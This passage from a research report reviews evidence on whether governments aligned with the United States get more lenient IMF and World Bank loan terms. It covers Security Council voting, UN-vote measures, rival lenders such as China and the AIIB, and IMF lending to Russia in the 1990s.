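Zimbabwe's votes changed more visibly. It served on the Council in 1991 and 1992, when the United States wanted support for measures against Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait. In April 1991, when it was not negotiating with the IMF, Zimbabwe voted against a US-backed resolution on Iraq's repression of the Kurds. In the second half of 1992, while negotiating a loan, it voted for two US-backed resolutions, one on the border between Iraq and Kuwait and the other on money from Iraqi oil sales.

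The journalist John Pilger reported that Zimbabwe was threatened with additional IMF conditions if it voted the wrong way. John Bolton, then the State Department official responsible for international organisations, told Dreher and colleagues that the United States did apply political pressure over important resolutions, but he did not recall using the IMF for this.

Zimbabwe's programme had 8.25 conditions a quarter, almost exactly the average. But the IMF required only two prior actions before the first payment, compared with about eight in the average programme. That payment was made on 11 September 1992, between the two votes. Dreher and colleagues see the low number of prior actions as a possible reward, since Zimbabwe had to meet these conditions around the time it was voting.

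The average is a poor guide to the typical programme because a few programmes had very many prior actions, as many as 98 in one case. Zimbabwe's votes also have an ordinary explanation. Nearly every other member voted the same way, with only Ecuador abstaining on the first resolution and only China on the second. The 1991 resolution had concerned how Iraq treated people inside its own borders, and a government could reasonably take a different view on that. If Pilger's report is right, the case shows that a Council seat can expose a borrower to threats of harsher terms as well as offers of easier ones.

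### When the United States steps in

A Council seat indicates how much a country matters to the IMF's major shareholders, but not whether it asks them for help. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, argues that these shareholders usually leave the IMF alone because they and its staff broadly agree on goals such as stable finances and open markets. The United States takes control only when it has an urgent interest in a particular borrower. The other shareholders tolerate this if it doesn't happen too often, because it keeps the most powerful member committed to the institution.

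The United States can do this with about a sixth of the votes because it is more active and better informed than other members. Most directors do not see the confidential briefs that set out how far IMF negotiators may go, and IMF officials told Stone they never provide these briefs. But the US director routinely interviewed the heads of IMF missions to Latin America before and after their trips. In a few major crises, senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations.

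To test the argument, Stone sorted IMF conditions from 1992 to 2002 into 19 categories, such as limits on foreign debt or changes to banking rules. The data cover 96 countries and leave out prior actions. Stone counted how many categories the IMF was due to check at each review, which averaged about six. This count measures how much of a government's policy the IMF was trying to control.

Countries that received more American aid had fewer categories of loan conditions, but only if they were also financially vulnerable. By Stone's estimates, the effect appears in countries that spend at least 18 percent of their export earnings on debt payments, have at least a tenth of their debt due within a year, and trade heavily. In a very vulnerable country with a capable administration, a large increase in aid (one standard deviation) reduced the number of categories by a third. Stone argues that governments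 have limited influence in Washington and save it for emergencies, so a government that isn't desperate for the loan negotiates with the IMF's staff like any other borrower.

Stone found that financial vulnerability made no difference in countries without American aid. This makes political influence a more likely explanation than a general IMF tendency to go easier on countries in trouble, although the countries that receive generous aid may also differ in ways the model doesn't include.

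The study also gives reason to doubt Vaubel's theory that IMF staff use conditions to gain power over borrowers. If they did, the most desperate borrowers should face the most conditions, since they are least able to refuse. But Stone found that governments keen to borrow had fewer categories of conditions than reluctant ones. This evidence is indirect because there is no record of every government that wanted a loan and did not get one, so Stone had to estimate each government's keenness from its circumstances. The IMF also seems to make allowances for politics inside the borrowing country. Each additional party in a governing coalition was associated with about 2 percent fewer categories, a pattern unrelated to American influence.

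Stone's findings partly conflict with those of Dreher and colleagues. Stone found that American aid narrowed the range of conditions in vulnerable countries, while Dreher and colleagues found that aid had no consistent effect on the number of conditions and that a Council seat had no robust effect on their range. This may be partly because Dreher and colleagues did not separate vulnerable borrowers from others. If the United States intervenes only for countries in serious trouble, an average over all borrowers will understate the effect on those countries. The studies also measure range differently. Stone counts the categories of conditions due at each review, while Dreher and colleagues count every area a programme ever covered.

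### Whether members have to vote with the United States

If the major shareholders are buying votes, members that vote against them should get nothing. Dreher, Lang and colleagues tested this with a new dataset of 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015, including drafts that failed or were vetoed. They compared members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year, members that disagreed at least once, and countries not on the Council. They measured how much money each country received from 1960 onwards, not the conditions attached to it.

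Security Council membership alone had no significant effect on IMF lending, which partly contradicts earlier research suggesting that Council members get more money from the IMF. But members that always voted with the United States received about 51 percent more from the IMF and about 42 percent more American aid, and their World Bank loans also rose. Members that disagreed with the United States at least once received no significant increase from the IMF.

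The 51 percent estimate reflects both whether a country gets an IMF loan and how large the loan is. Most countries take out no IMF loan in most years, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. The estimate therefore does not mean that a country due to borrow 100 million dollars would get 151 million if it voted the right way.

The form of the reward for voting with the United States also depended on whether a country was friendly with it, as judged by whether the country had recently received American aid. Friendly countries got more American aid but no significant increase from the IMF. Other countries got more from the IMF instead, with an estimated increase of over 200 percent. The pattern was similar when the researchers judged friendliness by votes in the UN General Assembly.

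Their explanation is that an American president can openly give aid to an ally but would face criticism at home for paying an unfriendly government. Few voters follow the IMF, so a president can support a loan there without attracting much notice. For example, American aid to Jordan, a close ally, more than doubled when it joined the Council in 2014, while IMF lending to the country stayed flat. Bangladesh joined in 1978 and in its second year began voting against the United States more often in the General Assembly. American aid to Bangladesh fell in 1979, but its new IMF loans rose from nothing to $85 million that year and to $400 million in 1980.

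A comparison with other lenders supports this account. Countries that voted with the United States did not get more money from the Islamic Development Bank, to which the United States does not belong, or from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where it has less influence. If these countries were borrowing more from every lender, their loans from these two banks should have risen too.

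Using votes also makes the Council a weaker test, because each government chooses how to vote, even if turn-taking decides who gets a seat. A government that is moving closer to the West might support the United States on the Council and also become more willing to accept an IMF programme, without trading one for the other. The researchers control for how closely each country's General Assembly votes matched those of the United States the year before, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences of this sort.

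The results for friends and others are also hard to reconcile with Stone's two studies, in which the countries with the most American aid had the shortest suspensions and, when they were vulnerable, the narrowest conditions. Both sets of results could be true, because an ally with regular American aid may mainly want the IMF to relax its terms, while a less friendly government may get a loan it would not otherwise have had. Nobody can confirm this from the voting study, because it has no data on conditions or suspensions.

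### What investors make of these loans

Investors lose money if they misjudge how strictly the IMF will treat a borrower, so their reactions are another kind of evidence. Oriola and Saadaoui studied monthly exchange rates in 119 countries from 1993 to 2019. They examined how exchange rates moved when the IMF approved a loan to a Council member, and whether this depended on which major power the member usually sided with in the General Assembly.

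After a loan, currencies tended to rise for members closer to the United States and fall for those closer to Russia. Closeness to China made no clear difference. Oriola and Saadaoui suggest that investors expect the United States to make sure its friends carry out their programmes, and expect weaker enforcement for friends of Russia.

That is nearly the opposite of what Stone found about enforcement. But a currency can also rise because investors expect the money to keep coming whatever the government does, which would fit Stone's findings well. We can't tell which explanation is right from the exchange rate alone. The results are also only marginally significant, as Oriola and Saadaoui acknowledge, so they are weak evidence for either one.

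### A seat on the IMF's own board

Research on the IMF's Executive Board raises the possibility that influential governments sometimes want more conditions, although this section has so far treated fewer conditions as a favour. Luongo studied two groups of African countries. Each group shares one seat on the board, and its members take turns holding it in an order set far in advance. This rotation is closer to random assignment than election to the Security Council is. Current and former IMF employees told Luongo that they had no reason to think anyone manipulated the order, though they could not definitively rule it out.

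Earlier studies, including one by Arias, Clark and Kaya (2025) that Luongo cites, also found that small countries benefit from a seat on the board. In many of the board's other groups, however, governments can compete for the seat. The winners may be more skilled at dealing with the IMF or more in need of its money, so the seat itself may not explain the benefit. The fixed African rotation largely avoids this problem.

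Between 1980 and 2019, a country had about four more conditions a year when one of its nationals was serving as director or deputy director than it otherwise would have had. Luongo counts years without a programme as having zero conditions, so some of the increase could come from board members borrowing more often, but a check limited to programme years gave broadly similar results.

Directors seem to use their position to help their own countries. In the records Luongo examined, 10 of the 19 loan negotiations with African borrowers that had a national on the board involved at least one director, compared with 34 of the 196 with African borrowers that did not. African directors also spoke for nearly twice as long at board meetings about their home countries.

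A government might want extra conditions because they let it blame the IMF for unpopular reforms it already favours, and because they may reassure investors. Luongo found significant increases in two kinds of condition that could help a government stay in power. The first concerns wages, pensions and labour law, and can weaken trade unions that might organise protests. The second concerns matters such as poverty, corruption and the environment, and can make a programme more popular. Conditions on debt, privatisation, trade and investment, which the United States tends to favour, did not increase significantly.

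Luongo takes this as evidence that the extra conditions serve the borrower and not the major shareholders, but the evidence is mixed. The estimated increase in conditions that the United States favours was about as large as the estimated increase in labour conditions, though less certain. Powerful members may therefore have pressed for some of the additions.

Even so, Luongo's result makes the number of conditions harder to interpret. The additional public-sector conditions for Security Council members, for instance, could be ones their governments wanted. Prior actions are probably a better sign of leniency than the total number of conditions, because borrowers must complete them before receiving money. Dreher and colleagues also found a more consistent reduction in prior actions than in other types of condition.

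## World Bank loans to governments aligned with the United States

The World Bank has the same major shareholders as the IMF, so political favouritism could affect its loans too. The economist Ravi Kanbur argued in 2000 that it had. In the 1980s and early 1990s the Bank kept releasing instalments of adjustment loans to Zaire and Senegal, although both governments repeatedly failed to meet the conditions. Kanbur could see no explanation except American and French pressure. But the Bank also has internal reasons to pay. Loan officers advance their careers by lending, new money helps a borrower repay old loans, and staff may not want to punish a poor country for its government's failures. Two cases can't show which of these reasons mattered, because any of them would lead the Bank to pay. A better test is whether the Bank pays governments aligned with the United States more readily than others.

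### Whether bad economic policy cost a government money

In *The political economy of conditionality*, Kilby (2009) ran such a test on 97 countries that received structural adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. An ideal test would compare the Bank's planned and actual payments on each loan and check them against the conditions. Researchers outside the Bank had no systematic access to those records, so Kilby used substitutes.

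The working paper in which Kilby first set out the test starts with a single tranche. If the government has met its target, the Bank pays the whole tranche. If it has missed the target by an amount *s*, the share that the Bank pays is

share paid = e^((a + bF)s)

where F is 1 for a friend of the United States and 0 for any other country. The number *a* is negative, so a bigger miss means a smaller payment. The number *b* is positive if friendship softens the penalty. If *a* and *b* cancel out, the Bank pays a friend in full however badly it misses the target.

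Kilby used inflation and changes in the exchange rate as proxies for *s*, because adjustment programmes typically aimed to reduce inflation and often required a devaluation. Payment figures were available only for whole countries, so the test uses everything the Bank paid a country in a year, including money for projects, and adjusts for the total size of the country's current loans. A country counts as a friend if, in the previous year, it sided with the United States more often on UN votes that the State Department considered important than on UN votes in general. Such a government seems to have moved from its usual position to please Washington. The test compares each country with itself over time.

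Countries that were not friends of the United States received less from the World Bank when their inflation was higher. When inflation was 20 percentage points higher, they received about $16 million less in a year, or 13 percent of a typical payment of $119 million. They also received about $9 million less when they kept their exchange rate steady than when they let the price of a dollar rise by the sample average of 58 percent. Among friends, payments had no clear link with inflation or the exchange rate.

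High inflation might slow every kind of World Bank loan by disrupting public spending, so Kilby repeated the test for years when a country had no adjustment loan and the Bank was paying only for projects. The pattern disappeared in those years, when higher inflation was associated with lower payments to countries aligned with the United States and made no difference for the others. This suggests that the main result does come from adjustment lending. The main result also held in Africa alone and in both halves of the period, although after 1995 aligned countries that failed to devalue lost some money too.

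Friends of the United States make up 87 percent of the sample, however, so only about 140 of the nearly 1,100 yearly observations show how the Bank treated other governments.

As in Stone's African study, general economic statistics are an imperfect measure of compliance. Inflation can be high because oil prices rise, even if a government carries out every promised reform, and it can be low even if the government refuses to sell a state company. The budget deficit would have shown a government's actions more directly, but Kilby had suitable figures for only 324 observations.

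*Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan 2020) points out that even a perfect measure of performance would not show whether the Bank excused breaches by governments aligned with the United States or set them easier targets to begin with. A government with 25 percent inflation has broken its conditions if the ceiling is 10 percent but not if it is 30 percent. Kilby acknowledges this but doubts that the targets differed enough to explain the whole gap. The abstract of Kilby's published article is more cautious than the working paper's. It describes payments as less dependent on economic performance in aligned countries, and drops the claim that the Bank enforced conditions more vigorously elsewhere.

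### Conditions on policy loans since 2005

The Bank's current policy loans remove much of this ambiguity. Their binding conditions are prior actions, which the Bank rarely waives, so any leniency is probably in the choice of reforms. Clark and Dolan studied these reforms in about 600 loans made between 2005 and 2018, using the Bank's database. They measured political closeness by the distance between governments' ideal points, which are political positions estimated from UN votes.

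A country whose alignment with the United States fell by one standard deviation had about 5 percent more conditions on its loans, spread over about 10 percent more policy areas. The average loan in these years had between seven and eleven conditions, so 5 percent is roughly half a condition. Moving from the most to the least aligned position in the data corresponds to about 30 percent more conditions, or two to three per loan, and about 60 percent more policy areas.

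The wording of the conditions also differed, with words such as "published" and "management" standing out in those for friendly countries and "law" and "budget" in those for other countries. Passing a law is usually harder than publishing a report, but comparing frequent words gives only a rough idea of how demanding the conditions were.

The result for the number of conditions loses statistical significance when Clark and Dolan drop the loans with missing economic data, which are over 40 percent of the total, and also when they allow for differences between individual years. The result for policy areas remains significant in both checks. For Security Council members at the IMF, the result for the number of conditions was firmer than the result for policy areas.

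### How staff might favour American allies without being asked

Clark and Dolan doubt that governments bargain for these easier terms. If they did, Security Council members should get easier terms too, because a seat makes a country's vote more valuable for two years. But neither Council members nor countries that received more American aid had fewer World Bank conditions. An official who had represented the United States on the boards of the IMF and the World Bank remembered ambassadors getting in touch about pending IMF agreements, but did not remember any country asking for easier World Bank conditions.

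They think the favouritism starts with the Bank's staff. Every three years, donors pledge money to the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, so the staff have reason to worry about the US Congress. Many members of Congress dislike policy loans because it is hard to tell what the money buys. Congress has passed laws that stop the American director from supporting certain loans, and since 1983 it has received an annual report on how countries vote at the UN. Staff who want to avoid trouble may put more conditions on loans to governments that Congress distrusts. They may also prepare loans to governments it likes more quickly, which leaves room for fewer reforms.

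The same bias could arise without anyone intending it, because Bank staff may trust the governments that American officials trust. The Bank has its headquarters in Washington, and about a quarter of its staff were American between 2006 and 2015, compared with 6 percent for the next largest nationality.

The evidence that World Bank staff anticipate what Washington wants is mostly indirect. Clark and Dolan found no sign of bargaining, but that doesn't show that staff do this. The officials they interviewed were surprised by the main finding and struggled to explain it. Clark and Dolan take this as a sign that the influence is indirect or unconscious, but officials would be just as surprised if the effect were very small or a statistical accident.

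Other research on the Bank's conditions has reached different conclusions. Hernandez (2017), *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, builds on a working paper that reviews this research. According to Hernandez, McLean and Schneider concluded in 2014 that the interests of major shareholders did not affect the Bank's conditions. They suggested that a shareholder could help a friendly government later, when the Bank was deciding whether to pay despite a breach. That option largely disappears when the Bank pays the whole loan at once. Another study found that Germany used its influence to add conditions on opening up trade, while the United States used its influence to reduce them. Major shareholders may therefore care about what a condition requires as well as which government has to meet it.

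If Clark and Dolan are right, giving the World Bank the greater independence from shareholders that Stone proposes for the IMF would not be enough. Staff free from instructions would still need American money and might still share American views. Kilby suggests going further by finding other sources of funding and ending the custom that lets the United States choose the Bank's president.

### Faster payments before elections

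Staff can also help a government through the timing of payments. Kersting and Kilby (2014), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, studied 5,367 investment projects that the Bank approved between 1984 and 2010. On average, the Bank took 36 months to pay out a quarter of a project's money.

| UN voting with the United States | No election coming | Competitive election within a year |
|---|---|---|
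| One standard deviation above average | 32.7 months | 30.4 months |
| One standard deviation below average | 39.6 months | 41.9 months |

An upcoming election thus sped up payments to aligned governments by about two months and slowed payments to the others by about the same amount. Governments pressing harder for money before an election would not by itself explain this difference, because that should speed up payments regardless of foreign policy. Better project management by aligned governments would not explain it either, because that advantage should not grow as an election approaches. Kersting and Kilby conclude that the payments serve an American interest in keeping friendly governments in office. The result held when they excluded elections held early or late, some of which a government might have timed to coincide with the money.

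The pattern did not extend to 1,014 policy loans, which require the economic reforms this report is mainly about. Kersting and Kilby suggest that such loans are less useful in an election campaign because they may require unpopular cuts. The finding about elections therefore shows that politics influences when the Bank pays, but it does not show that the Bank forgives broken conditions.

Their results for policy loans do offer some support for Kilby's earlier study. A government two standard deviations closer to the United States received three-quarters of its money about five months sooner, when the average wait was 15.5 months. Leniency over later tranches should show up at this stage. But the difference was not significant for the first quarter or half of the money, and the faster payment could also mean that aligned governments met their conditions sooner.

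### What a Security Council seat brings at the World Bank

A 2009 study by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found that temporary members of the Security Council received more World Bank projects. Together with Clark and Dolan's results, this suggests that a seat helps a country get projects but does not soften the conditions on its policy loans.

Clark and Dolan's count, however, excludes 22 supplemental loans, which add funds to an existing operation, because these had no conditions of their own and differ in substance from ordinary policy loans. Kersting and Kilby have written about the growth of supplemental lending at the Bank. If influential governments receive more of their money in this form, a count of conditions on ordinary loans will understate how well the Bank treats them.

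### How much of the evidence depends on UN votes

Many of these studies assume that a government that votes with the United States is important to it. *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* (Copelovitch and Powers, 2021) questions this assumption. Stone saw it as an advantage that General Assembly votes matter so little, but for the same reason they don't show how much a government values its ties with Washington. A government can also vote with the United States on many resolutions without being important to it, and an important partner such as Egypt or Pakistan can often disagree with it.

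Copelovitch and Powers compared borrowers' distance from the United States in UN voting with the size and conditions of their IMF loans since the early 1980s. The correlations were −0.07 for loan size and −0.03 for conditions, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Voting distance alone therefore accounts for about half a percent of the variation in loan size and even less of the variation in conditions.

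These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare very different countries without controlling for other differences between them. Copelovitch and Powers also compared each country with itself over time, controlling for its size, income and past programmes. In these models, a country that became less aligned with the United States by one standard deviation had about 10 more conditions, weighted by type, and was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to start a programme. The size of its loan did not change significantly.

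They then replaced UN votes with more demanding commitments. They measured how similar a country's treaty commitments were to those of the United States and how many international organisations both countries had joined. The table shows the results for a country one standard deviation further from the United States on each measure.

| Measure of distance from the United States | Chance of a new IMF programme | Size of the loan | Number of conditions |
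|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | 3.5 points lower | No clear change | About 10 more |
| Treaties | 6 points higher | About 60 percent larger | About 10 more |
| International organisations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Organisations with powers to enforce decisions | No clear change | No clear change | About 26 more |

When closeness to the United States is measured by treaties, closer countries had less access to IMF loans, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. Treaty ties largely follow trade, so this measure may partly identify prosperous trading partners that rarely need the IMF. The results for loan conditions are much more consistent. On three of the four measures, countries closer to the United States had fewer conditions, and Security Council members had significantly fewer in six of the eight models. The results are therefore a serious challenge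 to the claim that friends of the United States get more IMF money, but a weaker one to the claim that they get easier terms.

It is also hard to tell whether the results reflect alignment with the United States or with the five major shareholders as a group. Closeness to the group's average position often predicted the results as well as closeness to the United States alone. These governments tend to vote alike, but they do not always want the same thing from the IMF. In 1989, the American government strongly supported an increase in Mexico's IMF loan, but British and German opposition delayed it.

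The findings on IMF enforcement and conditions mostly use other measures of political ties, while those on the World Bank rely heavily on UN votes:

| Finding | Measure of political ties | Depends on General Assembly votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter IMF suspensions in Africa (Stone) | American aid, colonial ties, votes with France | Only the result for votes with France |
| No link between politics and interrupted IMF programmes (Reinsberg and colleagues) | UN votes, Council seats, aid | Partly |
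| Fewer IMF conditions for Council members (Dreher and colleagues) | Council seats | No |
| Narrower IMF conditions for vulnerable borrowers (Stone) | American aid | No |
| More IMF money for Council members that vote with the United States (Dreher, Lang and colleagues) | Council seats and Council votes | No |
| Stronger currencies after IMF loans (Oriola and Saadaoui) | UN votes and Council seats | Yes |
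| More IMF conditions for countries on its board (Luongo) | Board seats | No |
| World Bank payments less tied to economic performance (Kilby) | UN votes | Yes |
| Fewer World Bank conditions (Clark and Dolan) | UN votes | Yes |
| Faster World Bank payments before elections (Kersting and Kilby) | UN votes | Yes |
| More World Bank projects for Council members (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland) | Council seats | No |

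Copelovitch and Powers studied only the IMF, so they have not shown that the World Bank findings would change under other measures of alignment with the United States. But Clark and Dolan tried American aid and seats on the UN Security Council, and neither was linked to fewer conditions. This makes their result, which rests on UN votes, less secure than the IMF findings that rest on a Council seat. It may also mean that UN votes measure shared political views, which would fit Clark and Dolan's suggestion that staff trust governments that think as they do.

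### Borrowers that can go elsewhere

A government may also get easier terms because it has another lender. In the invented example from the section on Africa, an ordinary borrower complies because it would gain 5 units by breaking the condition but lose 10 during a ten-month suspension. If a Chinese loan reduces its loss from 1 unit a month to 0.4, it would lose only 4 units over the ten months, so it would gain more than it lost by breaking the condition. The lender's threat is as credible as before but no longer deters the borrower. By contrast, a shareholder that protects a borrower makes the lender less willing to carry out the threat.

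The World Bank may set fewer loan conditions when borrowers can get money from a rival. Hernandez studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that those receiving Chinese aid had 15 percent fewer World Bank conditions for every percentage-point increase in that aid. Better-off borrowers that received money from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates also had fewer conditions, but only until about 2000. Aid from the established Western donors rarely made a difference, and when it did, conditions increased. Extra money alone therefore does not explain the pattern. Chinese aid usually comes with few demands for policy reform, which makes it a more attractive alternative to World Bank loans.

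A rival's loan can also lead to stricter terms if it threatens a country's ability to repay its debts. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion deal with China, worth at least 90 percent of its annual output, that would have disqualified it from large-scale debt relief from the World Bank, the IMF and Western donors. The government cut the loan to $3 billion and dropped a clause that offered mining assets as security. The Congo still needed debt relief that only its other creditors could give, so China's money was not a full alternative.

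Clark and Dolan found no link between Chinese aid and World Bank conditions. Their data cover the whole world from 2005, while Hernandez's cover only Africa from 1980, so both results may be right. McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* offers a way to reconcile them. A borrower's threat to turn to China is credible only if China is likely to provide the money, and past Chinese aid and foreign policies similar to China's suggest it will. McLean found that borrowers with these ties had fewer World Bank conditions overall, and fewer on politically sensitive matters such as courts and government transparency. An authoritarian government has good reason to use its bargaining power to avoid these sensitive conditions, since they could weaken its hold on office.

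Some borrowers have bargaining power because the Bank needs their business. Zheng (2023) argues in *The Bargaining Power of Borrower Countries and the World Bank's Conditionality* that large, creditworthy countries such as India, Brazil and Mexico are especially valuable customers, because their interest payments add to the Bank's capital and their reliability helps it keep the top credit rating that lets it borrow cheaply. They can also raise money from investors, so they have less need to accept conditions they dislike. Zheng reports that their policy loans had less stringent conditions between 2005 and 2021. Punishing such a borrower would hurt the Bank's finances, even if no shareholder cares about the borrower's government.

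The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a lender led by China, opened in 2016 and gave many World Bank borrowers another source of loans. Its 57 founding members included 27 World Bank borrowers. In the AIIB's first three years, those borrowers took on over 20 percent fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects a year than before. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao argue in *Strategic Evaluations* (2025) that the World Bank tried to win them back by grading their projects more generously. A good grade can help a government get future loans and claim credit for the project at home, and other borrowers are unlikely to notice the generous grading and ask for the same treatment.

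Qian and colleagues examined 3,192 projects that the World Bank evaluated between 2007 and 2020. After 2016, staff rated projects in the AIIB's founding member countries about 0.11 points higher on a six-point scale than would otherwise have been expected, though this overall result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The increase was larger (about 0.2 points) and statistically stronger for projects financed by the Bank's arm for the poorest countries, where ratings help determine how much money a country receives. Countries that joined the AIIB later had no such increase.

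The founders' projects may really have improved, and a rating is not a loan condition. Two of the three World Bank economists Qian and colleagues interviewed found the argument plausible, while the third knew of no political influence on ratings. Still, protection by the United States probably does not explain the higher ratings. The United States had lobbied its allies not to join the AIIB, and it later withheld support from World Bank loans to allies that had joined, though the Bank approved the loans anyway.

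## Russia and South Korea in the 1990s

The cases of Russia and South Korea help show how a powerful government gets its way on a particular loan, which statistics on many borrowers can't. Both countries mattered greatly to the United States in the 1990s, but Russia kept getting IMF money after missing its targets, while South Korea had to promise to open its financial markets to foreign firms in return for its loan.

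When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, was reluctant to give Russia large sums without evidence of reform. It left much of the job of aiding Russia to the IMF, which supplied about three-quarters of Russia's loans from international institutions in the 1990s, according to *The Role of the International Financial Institutions During the Transition in Russia* (Lopez-Claros, 2002). *The IMF and Russia in the 1990s* (Odling-Smee, 2006) explains that the G7 expected the IMF to hold Russia to its usual standards, but sometimes wanted it to lend even when Russia fell short, to show support for President Boris Yeltsin. Odling-Smee headed the IMF department that dealt with Russia from 1992 to 2003.

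The table is based mainly on Odling-Smee's figures, and the dollar amounts are approximate. In all, the IMF paid out about 22 billion dollars, or 63 percent of what it had approved.

| Loan approved | Amount in dollars | Share paid out |
|---|---|---|
| August 1992 | 1 billion | All |
| June 1993 | 1.5 billion | All |
| April 1994 | 1.5 billion | All |
| April 1995 | 6.8 billion | All |
| March 1996 | 10 billion | 74 percent |
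| July 1998 (additional money) | 10 billion | 38 percent |
| July 1999 | 4.5 billion | 14 percent |

### The first four loans

In June 1992 the IMF's staff and the Russian government could not agree on how quickly to bring down inflation and the budget deficit. The IMF's *Russia*, a chapter of its official history, recounts how the G7 got a deal in time for its July summit. A German official called Michel Camdessus, the IMF's Managing Director, and urged him to go to Moscow. Camdessus replied that he needed an invitation, so the German chancellor asked Yeltsin to issue one. After Russia offered a tighter budget and the IMF dropped its demand for higher energy prices, Camdessus reached an agreement. He flew to the summit on its opening day.

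The IMF had so little confidence in this programme that it set a minimum level of reserves high enough to stop Russia from spending the loan. By October the programme was off track, and Camdessus tried to talk the government out of drawing the money. The government drew the full amount anyway in November and December. Russia raised its reserves as promised, but only by falling further behind on payments to other creditors, which it had promised not to do.

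The 1993 loan came from a new IMF facility with looser standards for countries leaving central planning. Russia received all $1.5 billion at once and could spend it, so the IMF had little leverage for the rest of the year. In September, IMF managers told staff not to discuss more money until the Russian government took the existing programme more seriously.

Nationalists and communists did well in Russia's December 1993 elections. Al Gore, the US vice president, said in Moscow that the IMF had been slow to recognise the hardship its conditions caused. The US Treasury disagreed and continued to support strict conditions. In March 1994, according to Odling-Smee, Camdessus accepted a weaker programme than he wanted to avoid more pressure from the G7. In the second half of that year, the budget deficit and the central bank's lending to the government were both about 50 percent higher than the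 programme allowed. On 11 October the rouble lost 21 percent of its value.

That crash changed Russian policy at least as much as the IMF's advice did. The April 1995 loan came with monthly reviews, and Russia met all its numerical targets in nine of the twelve months. *Russia and the Rest* (Stone 1999) counts eight IMF agreements with Russia since 1992, of which Russia fully carried out only one, presumably the 1995 loan. Even then, the government met its deficit target partly by not paying wages, pensions and suppliers. Unpaid companies then withheld their taxes, which made the following years' targets harder to meet.

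### The 1996 loan and the presidential election

On 26 March 1996, less than three months before Yeltsin stood for re-election against a communist, the IMF approved a loan to Russia of about 10 billion dollars over three years. Michel Camdessus, the IMF's managing director, said in a speech soon afterwards that about 4 billion would be available in the first year, and acknowledged that the loan had raised "many probing questions". Russia had just completed its one successful IMF programme, so the decision was not obviously a favour.

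The monthly reviews look more political. Before the first round of voting in June, the IMF twice raised the monthly limits on the budget deficit. The first increase let the government pay overdue wages with new foreign loans, and the second covered unexpectedly high interest costs. Russia missed its target for reserves in May, but the IMF still paid the next instalment of about $340 million on 28 June, five days before the final round. The first real delay came after Yeltsin won, when the instalment due in mid-July arrived in late August.

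This timing fits a wish to help Yeltsin, but it also has an innocent explanation. The August delay came after Russia missed its end-of-June targets for reserves, credit and the deficit, and the IMF could not have acted on those figures before the election.

For the next two years, Russia kept missing targets and the IMF kept delaying payments, usually for a month or two. It made no payment between 11 October and 18 December 1996 and skipped two monthly instalments in early 1997. The instalment due in February 1998 arrived at the end of June. The IMF often relaxed future targets when it resumed payments, which Odling-Smee attributes mostly to the government's failure to carry out the agreed policies rather than to events outside its control. This closely matches Stone's account of enforcement, in which important borrowers lose access to money but soon get it back on softer terms.

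Leniency sometimes undercut the Russian officials who most wanted reform. In December 1997 Anatoly Chubais, a deputy prime minister, was trying to seize the assets of two companies that had not paid their taxes. The prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, wanted to go easier on them and asked Camdessus to agree, promising to improve tax collection. Camdessus released the next instalment without insisting on action against the companies. This gave other companies reason to conclude that the government was not serious about collecting unpaid taxes.

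*Political Conditionalities* (2026), an article based on the IMF's archives and interviews, disputes the common view that the IMF forced harsh policies on Russia. Odling-Smee quotes a Russian reformer, Vladimir Mau, as saying that Russians had proposed many of the conditions. Part of the Russian government had therefore wanted those conditions, including any that the IMF didn't enforce.

The IMF was patient partly because of American pressure, but also because Camdessus and his deputy, Stanley Fischer, believed they had more influence over Russia while talks and payments continued, and because Camdessus had come to trust Chernomyrdin personally. Odling-Smee writes that the G7 never openly pushed the IMF to lend on weak conditions, but created an atmosphere in which the IMF preferred supporting weak policies to stopping payments. The telephone calls of 1992 seem to have been more direct pressure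 than he describes.

### The 1998 default

By early 1998 the Asian financial crisis had made investors nervous, and falling oil prices were reducing Russia's revenue. On 31 May the White House publicly endorsed more international lending to Russia, which left the IMF less room to refuse. The IMF paid the overdue February instalment a month later. On 20 July it approved the additional 10 billion dollars, and two days later it paid out 4.8 billion, including some money from the 1996 loan. The Russian parliament had just passed many of the measures the government had promised, but rejected two important ones, on income tax and the pension fund.

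In *Policy Lessons from the Russian Economic Crisis*, Stone (1998) considers both the June and July payments questionable, because Russia had already missed its targets and would commit to little. Odling-Smee defends the July package as a reasonable gamble, because a new government seemed determined to fix the budget and investors might have regained confidence.

On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on about 40 billion dollars of rouble bonds, halted Russian banks' debt payments to foreign creditors and let the rouble fall. The IMF withheld the instalment due in September and paid nothing more from either loan.

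Rumours later spread that people close to Yeltsin had stolen the July money. According to Odling-Smee, the supposed proof was forged, and an audit found that the central bank had used the money to support the rouble. But the central bank had misreported its reserves in 1996, and the IMF's investigation of this helped delay the next loan until July 1999. Monthly payments in 1996 had depended partly on reserves, and even the reported figures fell short in several months. Russia's real record may therefore have been worse than the IMF believed when it paid.

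A member of the US Congress made a broader accusation in *The United States and Russia, Part U*, the record of a hearing, saying that Chubais had admitted that Russia lied to the IMF to get its latest rescue. This is a politician's second-hand account, and the member did not specify which figures were false.

The IMF paid only one instalment of the 1999 loan. It withheld the next in November, officially because Russia had not finished reforming the central bank's accounting and its dealings with its foreign subsidiaries. Yet Russia's budget and monetary policies were broadly on target, and the IMF had seldom stopped a payment over reforms of this kind. Odling-Smee attributes the decision to the G7, whose governments had wanted patience when Russia was missing its budget targets but turned against it after press reports of corruption and the start of the second war in Chechnya.

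### Whether a cut-off would have been dangerous

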